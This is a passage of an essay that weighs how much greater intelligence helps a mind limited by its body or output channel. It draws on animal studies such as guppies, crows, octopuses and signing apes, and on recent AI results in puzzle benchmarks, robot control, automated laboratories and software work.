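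A larger brain is useful to a guppy only if it helps the fish do something that matters outside a test. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, let them settle in, and added a pike cichlid, which eats guppies. After 13 weeks, about 50% of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained females. Among males, 38% of the large-brained fish and 40% of the small-brained fish survived, which was too close to show a difference.

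The researchers suggest that the males may have gained nothing because large-brained males are also more colourful, which makes them easier for a predator to see, but the experiment did not test this. Van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015) found in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* that large-brained females spent less time swimming up to inspect a model predator. A guppy can do this without better fins if it judges sooner that it has seen enough.

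### Why evolution may pass up a gain

The larger brains also had drawbacks. The large-brained guppies had smaller guts and 19% fewer offspring, according to National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains*. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies alone in four-litre tanks, with plenty of food and no predators. Greater intelligence is of little use in those conditions, but the fish still have to support their larger brains. Large-brained fish lived for 1,044 days on average, while small-brained fish lived for 1,274 days, or 22% longer.

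These drawbacks weaken one of the main reasons for thinking that a dog would gain little from a better mind, which is that dogs would already have evolved one if their bodies could make use of it. Natural selection favours a larger brain only if, despite its drawbacks, it increases the number of surviving descendants. If a species stays no cleverer, the benefits of greater intelligence may have been smaller than the drawbacks.

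As a rough illustration, suppose that a larger brain makes a female guppy 15% more likely to survive to breed, which is about the advantage in the streams, but that she then has 19% fewer young. She will leave 1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93 times as many descendants as other females, so selection will favour smaller brains even though larger ones help females escape predators. To break even, she would need to be about 23% more likely to survive. The two figures come from different experiments, so this calculation doesn't predict what would happen to wild guppies.

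The return to intelligence, V(I′, C) − V(I, C), doesn't include the resources that the extra intelligence requires. These can be a heavy burden for an animal that has to find its own food. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. National Geographic also describes a "grey ceiling", the point at which a species' brains are so large, and its breeding so slow, that it risks extinction. This ceiling comes from the resources that brains require and would exist even if the species had perfect hands.

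A pet dog's owner pays for its food, so a brain that used more energy would be little burden to the dog. The dog's goals also differ from what natural selection favours. A neutered dog can't reproduce, but it could still use a better mind to get more walks and treats.

A species may not have evolved greater intelligence even if the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. The necessary variation may not have existed, or the species' surroundings may have changed too recently for its brain to adapt. Biologists also still disagree about the drawbacks. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped propose that human ancestors evolved smaller guts as their brains grew, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other animals. A survey of mammals led by Karin Isler found no link between larger brains and smaller guts, although large-brained species stored less fat.

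### Crows and octopuses

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools with their beaks, even though a beak seems poorly suited to making things. Rowlands, in *Animals Are More Rational Than You Think*, describes how they whittle sticks into hooks to pull food out of holes. Some can also join two sticks to reach a button that neither would reach alone, and a few may manage this on the first try. In experiments with wild-caught crows, hooked tools got food out several times faster than plain ones, so the benefit of a clever idea can be measured in this case.

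However, these crows have unusually straight bills, which help them hold a stick in line with their eyes, and their two eyes' fields of view overlap more than those of other crows. Tool use may have shaped both traits. Rooks are a better test because they have more ordinary bills and aren't known to use tools in the wild. Captive rooks still learned to use stones and sticks, and some bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Rooks are physically and mentally capable of using tools, but they presumably have easier ways to get food in the wild.

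*Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* compares songbirds, which all work mainly with their beaks. Species with larger brains solved more problems in captivity, as did species that observers had recorded using more new ways of getting food in the wild. Species known mainly for eating new kinds of food did not solve more. Beaks vary in shape, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the birds' bodies differed much less than those of a bear and a mongoose.

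Octopuses are much better equipped than crows. An octopus has eight flexible arms with suckers that can grip and taste, and about half a billion neurons, most of them in the arms. Rowlands mentions that the veined octopus makes a shelter from coconut shell halves. If intelligent animals were held back mainly by a lack of good limbs, one might expect octopuses to make more varied tools than crows do, but as far as anyone knows, they don't.

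Octopuses' short, solitary lives may be part of the reason. Most live for only a year or two, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so a young octopus has nobody to teach it and little time to learn for itself. A young New Caledonian crow can stay with its parents for more than a year, around the tools they have used.

Bandini and Tennie think many animals work out tool use for themselves. Even if young crows do, a year beside tool-using adults gives them many chances to try, and an octopus has no such help. An octopus also lives in water, where it can't light a fire and may have less reason to make a hook. Comparing crows and octopuses shows that limbs alone don't determine what an animal achieves, but it can't show how much an octopus would gain from a longer life or a different brain.

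### Words for apes

Several projects came close to the channel test by giving an ape a better way to communicate and watching what it did. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home and trying to teach her to speak, at first by moving her lips with their fingers. After years of effort, she could say about four words, including "mama" and "cup", in a hoarse whisper, so each word she spoke could carry at most about two bits of information.

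Allen and Beatrix Gardner thought the voice was the problem. In 1966 they began teaching a young chimpanzee called Washoe signs from American Sign Language, and after about four years she used some 130 of them. She could also name objects in pictures for observers who could not see the pictures. One sign chosen from 130 carries up to seven bits of information. Viki and Washoe were only two animals, but the difference between them is strong evidence that a chimpanzee's voice, or its control of its voice, was what limited how many words it could produce.

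Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show that a chimpanzee could form sentences. His team taught a chimpanzee called Nim about 125 signs and recorded more than 19,000 combinations that Nim made. At first Terrace thought the order of the signs followed rules. Then he studied films of Nim and saw that he often repeated part of what his teacher had just signed and rarely began an exchange.

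Nim's combinations also stayed short, averaging about one and a half signs, while a child's sentences grow longer. His longest had 16 signs, which could in theory carry about 111 bits. It was a request for an orange, made up almost entirely of "give", "me", "eat", "orange" and "you", repeated in different orders. His output channel could have carried much more information than this request contained.

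Some critics replied that Nim was a poor test, because dozens of teachers had come and gone and many of his lessons were drills in a bare room. Later researchers found that he signed more spontaneously in relaxed conversation. This is a fair objection to the figures for imitation, but it doesn't show that he could form sentences.

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh worked with Kanzi, a bonobo, without using drills. Kanzi picked up his first symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. He later used a board with more than 200 symbols, each standing for a word. When he was eight, researchers gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to guess from routine what to do. He carried out about 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl.

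Kanzi understood far more than he expressed. Most of his messages were short, and nearly all were requests. Bandini and Tennie cite him as an example of an enculturated animal, one that has had extensive contact with people or training from a young age, so his behavior doesn't show what an ordinary bonobo would do. But the limit on his output is more striking because he had good teachers, a large board and years of practice.

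In all these projects, a better channel of communication helped a great deal at first and much less later. The apes quickly went beyond Viki's four words, but none of them used the new channel to converse anything like a child. By then, the main limit seems to have been their minds rather than the channel. Dogs using soundboards may be reaching a similar limit with a much smaller vocabulary.

### Could a monkey's throat produce speech?

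Viki's failure to speak could have come from the shape of her throat or from her brain's control of it. In 1969 Philip Lieberman and colleagues used a model of a dead macaque's vocal tract to estimate which vowels a monkey could produce, and found only a small range. Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues tried again in 2016 with X-ray films of a live macaque calling, eating and smacking its lips. They traced about a hundred shapes of its vocal tract and calculated the sound each would make.

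The range was much wider and included five vowels that people could easily tell apart, similar to those in "bit", "bet", "bat", "but" and "bought". The researchers also produced an artificial version of a monkey asking "Will you marry me?", which sounds strange but is quite understandable. They concluded that monkeys' vocal tracts are capable of speech, but their brains can't control them well enough to speak.

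Lieberman objected that the model still could not produce certain vowels, such as the one in "see", that listeners find especially easy to recognise. He said he had never claimed that monkeys could make no speech sounds, only that their speech would be harder to understand than ours. Fitch and colleagues answered that a language could do without those vowels, which seems right, since five distinct vowels are enough for many human languages. A more serious gap is that separate shapes don't show that a monkey could move its tongue and lips between them as fast as speech requires.

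If Fitch and colleagues are right, macaques use their vocal tracts far less well than they could, so the saturation premise fails for this part of their bodies. But a cleverer macaque might still be unable to speak, because monkeys largely lack the direct nerve connections that people have from the cortex to the cells that control the larynx. These connections could be counted as part of the brain, or as part of the output channel because they carry the mind's choices to the muscles. Better memory or planning would not help a macaque pronounce a word it already wanted to say, since it would need better nerves to do so.

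### What varies together

The same problem affects the most obvious comparison, between chimpanzees and people. People have brains about three times as large, but they also have better hands and voices, a richer diet, a longer childhood and other people to learn from. We can't tell from the difference in achievement how much each of these contributed, especially since some may be useful only in combination.

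Comparing many species helps, but related animals tend to share several advantages. Results can also depend on which species researchers compare. Group living made no detectable difference across the 39 species in the zoo experiment, but *Big Cat Coalitions* describes a similar test in which lions did better than leopards and tigers, which live alone. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review of self-control research, notes that studies of social life and ecology have reached contradictory conclusions and the link between brain size and cognitive ability is still highly controversial.

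Culture is especially hard to separate from the rest because it can change what an animal achieves without changing its body or brain. People 20,000 years ago had much the same hands and brains as people today, but they could not fly to another continent. Likewise, a chimpanzee raised among others that crack nuts has stones, shells and examples around it that a chimpanzee raised without nut-cracking lacks.

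Dog breeds can be compared within a single species, though their bodies vary enormously. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a study in which breeds with larger brains were better at holding back from an action. These breeds usually have larger bodies too, with longer legs and stronger jaws, but neither should make it easier for a dog to resist food.

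## Evidence from AI systems

Minds and bodies vary together across species, but people can change an AI's mind separately from its inputs and outputs. A company can replace a model with a better one that also reads and writes text, or connect its existing model to a robot arm. Comparing an old model with a new one is still not a pure test of intelligence, because new models usually know more as well as reason better. But it isolates intelligence much better than comparing species such as bears and mongooses.

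### Puzzle games with a few buttons

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games for testing AI, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded. The games have no instructions, so players must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Players see a grid of up to 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours, which the software writes out as text for a model. The model can press one of a few buttons, such as up, down or undo, or click on a square. A grid therefore carries at most 16,384 bits of information (64 × 64 squares at 4 bits each), a click at most 12 bits and a button press about 3.

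A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so it gets little credit for finishing a game if it takes many more actions than they do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the test came out in March 2026, none of the biggest laboratories' models scored even 1%, as Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reported. Scores on ARC Prize's standard setup then rose quickly. The Claude models in this table come from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI:

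| Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|
| Best models in March 2026 | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the two highest scores in November, Claude's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and GPT's in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

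Around the time it published *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from one action to the next. Developers may also have trained later models on similar games, since 25 of the games are public. But the grids and buttons stayed the same, and neither change seems big enough to explain a rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months. The Decoder reports that the ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and solved five games that no model had solved before.

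GPT-6 Astra also scored higher with more reasoning effort. On the standard setup, it scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off, however, it scored 35.2%, about twice its score at low effort.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need. With a different setup that let it remember more, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The comparison counts actions rather than seconds, so people's slower hand movements can't explain the difference.

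The players were not experts, and they earned a $5 bonus for each game they completed but nothing extra for using fewer actions, so they could probably have used fewer if they had tried. Still, the result shows that the saturation premise fails for these games, because a typical person achieves much less with the buttons than a better player can.

However, the designers chose games that people could win with these controls, just as researchers choose problems that a dog can manage with its paws. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

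### What the adapted setup changed

GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 70.3% to 100% with a setup that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. The adapter changes what the model remembers, but it doesn't show the model any more of the game or give it any new buttons. The higher score therefore only looks like a successful channel test, in which the same mind does better with better equipment.

In the standard setup, the software discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The model can still see its past moves and any notes it wrote. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the software also drops the oldest messages. Even at one character per square, that limit leaves room for only about 42 full grids, and some games run to hundreds of grids.

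The adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, condenses the earlier parts instead of cutting them off. When OpenAI tried these two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort, even with its reasoning switched off. On the standard setup, much of its extra reasoning probably went into rederiving information it had already obtained.

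Memory is part of cognition, so the adapter's success is mainly evidence about the value of better cognition, not of better senses or limbs. A dog that immediately forgot each step of opening a gate would be very bad at it, even with better paws.

Other setups change more than memory. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with a setup called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model began with a program for finding its way, then added others for combat, for predicting where patrols would go, and for checking those predictions against what happened. ARC Prize warns against comparing these results directly with those of the human testers, who didn't even have a scratch pad.

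### A proof is only text

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 7.8% on the puzzle games, had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. It concerns networks of points joined by lines, where removing any one line would not split the network. The conjecture is that in every such network, one can choose loops so that each line belongs to exactly two of them.

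People already had the senses and hands they needed to prove this, but they lacked the idea. A 50-page proof has about 100,000 characters, which a fast typist could type in under three hours. That is very little time compared with the decades the problem stayed open.

However, this kind of success is easier in mathematics than in most fields. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that AI does well in mathematics because software can check the answers and generate any number of practice problems. Nobody can simulate the whole open-ended world in the same way. He is right that a proof about loops is little evidence of whether a model could unblock a drain, which we can test only by giving the model something to move.

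### The robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment that almost reverses the case of the clever dog, by giving people a dog-shaped body without a dog's mind. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Each team had to program a four-legged robot to fetch beach balls. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet and its own ideas.

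The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed, and only it made substantial progress towards getting the robot to fetch a ball by itself. Anthropic adds that this team wrote about nine times as much code and did especially well at connecting to the robot and detecting the ball. The team without Claude did better on some tasks that involved steering the robot by hand.

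There were only two teams, so much of the difference between them could have come from who was on them. But both teams had the same kind of robot, so the faster team's advantage did not come from better legs or cameras. Written advice helped people do more with the same kind of robot.

In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 work alone. Before the first experiment, they had found that Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, could not do the tasks by itself. Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams* reports three trials in which a researcher connected a laptop to the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and the move from one task to the next.

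Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 was about 20 times as fast as the best human team had been with Opus 4.1's help, but the robot still failed to fetch the ball.

A better model made far better use of the same laptop and robot, but its speed at the earlier steps was worth little to anyone who just wanted the ball. The failure doesn't show that the robot's body was inadequate. Getting a robot to a rolling ball takes continual small corrections, and a model can be good at writing code without being good at those. Many real dogs would have chased the ball easily without being able to write code.

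### Robot arms

For several years, language models mostly planned what a robot should do, while other software controlled its movements. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* gives the example of SayCan, a 2022 Google system that could plan to clean up a spill by getting a rag and going to the spill, but needed separate software to pick up the rag. Turning plans into movements was the harder part of many tasks.

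General models were still poor at controlling robots in July 2026. Anthropic tested them on a well-known set of tasks for a robot arm, and the best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time. MolmoAct, a smaller model trained specifically to control robots, had scored 86%. The arm could do most of the tasks, so the general models failed mainly because they controlled it poorly.

Their control then improved quickly. When Robocurve, an independent evaluator, had models put a block into a bowl, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 95%. RoboDojo tests how well a model can control a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, GPT-6 Astra 29.8% and Fable 5.2 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said Fable 5.2 also beat most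 of the AI systems built specially for robots. With physical robots, Fable 5.2 solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap.

These are close to ideal intelligence tests, because the arms stayed the same while the models changed. They also weaken Marcus's objection a little, since the newer models handled objects in ways their developers had not trained them for. But solving a puzzle cube is a well-defined task with a clear end, and a better score at moving blocks may reflect better spatial reasoning more than better thinking in general.

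Cleverer models can also be too slow. Developers keep specialised robot models small so that the models can react in time. One such model, π0, takes 73 milliseconds to plan the next second of movement, while GPT-6 Astra has to pause for seconds between movements. Claude Opus 5 managed to put a block in a bowl that somebody had covered with paper, but it took seven minutes, while a specialised model took seven seconds.

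If a task has a deadline, more intelligence can even make performance worse, because the more intelligent system may decide too late. A slow model can build a tower of blocks but can't catch a falling block. Chong Zhang, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that a single large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, at Princeton, doubted that Astra would take over, because it is slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on board a robot. Even if Shen is right, a large model could plan and leave the movements to a small one, much as people walk without consciously planning each muscle movement.

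### Automated laboratories

An AI can run physical experiments without controlling a robotic arm itself if a laboratory has machines that follow written instructions. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost of making the protein by 40%.

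The laboratory gave the model a way to act and a kind of sense, since each round produced information about chemistry that the model couldn't have worked out from reading. Kelly's argument that thinking can't replace experiments still holds, but the model could do the experiments through the laboratory.

The project doesn't show how much of the saving came from intelligence. A simple program that varied the ingredients at random would also have found some good mixtures among 36,000. To measure what intelligence contributed, somebody would have to give a weaker model the same robots and the same number of tries and compare the results.

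### Patients and programmers

The writer known as Alberto argues in *GPT-6 Astra* that models have become so good at tests that their effect on the real world is the only useful measure left. Gains on that measure have been smaller and slower.

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial had received rentosertib, a drug the company had found with AI to treat lung scarring. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before a company asks for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

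A better model can't shorten the wait much, because lungs scar slowly and doctors need time to see whether patients who take the drug do better than those who don't.

However, a better model could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better choices raised this to one in five, companies would need half as many trials for each successful drug, even if each trial took as long as before.

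Software doesn't need trials on patients, and a model can write all of it as text. Yet MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

One possible explanation comes from Amdahl's law. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases became 1.3 times as frequent, the formula gives w ≈ 0.64, so writing code would have been only about 36% of the work of a release. The rest would be work such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. Alternatively, programmers may have split their work into smaller pieces, which would count as more activity, or started more projects that they never finished.

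Greater skill at solving problems also helps users little if a model misinterprets what they want. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but lacking in wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble interpreting what the user meant. Several users praised it for mathematics, but a team of 30 who tried it on their ordinary work went back to other models.

As with Kelly's slow cells, none of these delays comes from a lack of limbs. They are evidence that intelligence often isn't the limiting factor, but not that the body is.

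### What might hold intelligence back

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei listed five things that could limit what intelligence achieves. His factors are on the left, with examples:

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Lungs that take months to change |
| Need for data | Physicists without a collider |
| Intrinsic complexity | Weather more than two weeks ahead |
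| Constraints from people | Approval of a new drug |
| Physical laws | The speed of light |

The list doesn't include a lack of limbs. Amodei assumed that a powerful AI would have no body but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He expected the listed factors to limit intelligence severely at first, but thought it would gradually find ways around some of them, for instance by inventing faster experiments. The robotic laboratory is a small example of such a workaround. The drug trial shows that some delays remain two years later. This isn't surprising, because Amodei was writing about AI more powerful than any that existed in 2024.

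In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

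The coding figures fit their view well, since software firms can adopt AI more easily than most organisations can and still released only 30% more. But the figures also fit Amodei's view that the delays are partly temporary. Similarly, many factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rearranged their machines. The two views would lead to different predictions if AI also began to do the organising, by reviewing code and deciding what to build. If releases then caught up with coding, people would have been a temporary limit.

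Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that advances in AI design alone cannot produce general intelligence, because some of the constraints are legal, economic or cultural. This seems to confuse intelligence with power. If the law doesn't let an AI sign a contract, the AI can do less but is just as intelligent.

Chollet has changed the form of his argument since the octopus essay. He now describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, or how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill. This ratio has an upper limit, because no mind can learn more from its experience than the experience contains. He concludes that intelligence can't rise past this limit and that clever people may already be fairly close to it. He allows that machines have other advantages, such as speed and memory.

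His own foundation's test gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement there is. On a hypothetical level that takes at least 20 actions even for somebody who knows the solution, a typical player might take 60. If GPT-6 Astra takes 51.7% fewer, it needs about 29. The player would then use 40 actions to find out how the level works and Astra 9, so Astra would learn more than four times as efficiently. A perfect learner could save at most 9 more actions, so Astra would already be close to the bound.

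Chollet's bound, if he is right about it, limits only how much a mind can learn from a given amount of experience. A mind at the bound could still achieve more by collecting more experience, remembering it better or working for longer.

Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan approach the subject from the other direction and ask whether a mind needs a body at all. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), they define intelligence as having four abilities:

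- being motivated to reach some states rather than others;
- predicting what will happen;
- understanding causes;
- learning from experience.

They argue that an agent can have all four without a body as long as it has grounding, meaning that its symbols are consistently linked to something outside them. A program that trades on the internet has such links because its account really grows or shrinks.

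Ma and Narayanan imagine an AI that has to earn money online. It can write code, browse the web and sell its work. A cooperative person does whatever it asks, such as transferring money or getting past a website that blocks bots, but contributes no ideas. They argue that such an agent could do tasks as complex as those its human partner could do.

One objection is that digital environments provide too little information to stand in for reality. Some reply that this limit is practical, not theoretical, but concede that intelligence will probably come first from AI with bodies. That prediction is arguably already out of date, since language models trained mainly on text and images now prove theorems.

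The argument is persuasive about whether a bodiless mind can be intelligent, but a mind could be very intelligent and still have little power. The imagined agent also relies on a person's hands and legal identity, so it is less bodiless than it seems. If that person stopped helping, the agent could still write code but might not be able to get paid.

### Where the comparison with dogs fails

A dog with a human mind would also need a cooperative person, but an AI can find one far more easily because it already shares a language with people. The dog's owner would first have to realise that its barks meant something. The dog could also usually reach only one household, while an AI can give instructions to millions of people at once. Even at only 10 bits a second each, a million conversations carry 10 million bits a second.

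People can also copy an AI, whereas a clever dog would have to do all its own thinking and would need to sleep. Hindustan Times describes an Anthropic experiment in which an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which are copies that each do part of the work, and after eight days the system ran on a laptop. If a thousand of them had worked all the time, they would have done about 22 years of work.

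Each copy of an AI costs money to run. GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard setup cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted. But the cost is falling fast. A smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 98.2% with the adapter for about $1,500, or $27 a game. As with a guppy's larger brain, more intelligence has to be useful enough to justify what it takes to run, but an AI's costs can fall within months.

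An AI can also write software that works for it afterwards, as GPT-6 Astra did in the maze game. A mind can make software through text alone, and anyone with the right computer can run it, whereas a dog can make almost nothing with its jaws that keeps working after it lets go.

For these reasons, the gains from smarter AI probably overstate what a dog would gain from the same improvement. But a dog with a human mind would start with some advantages over AI. It could already run, balance and catch without thinking about each movement, and it could smell where a person has been. General models are only starting to control bodies well, and most of them have no body.
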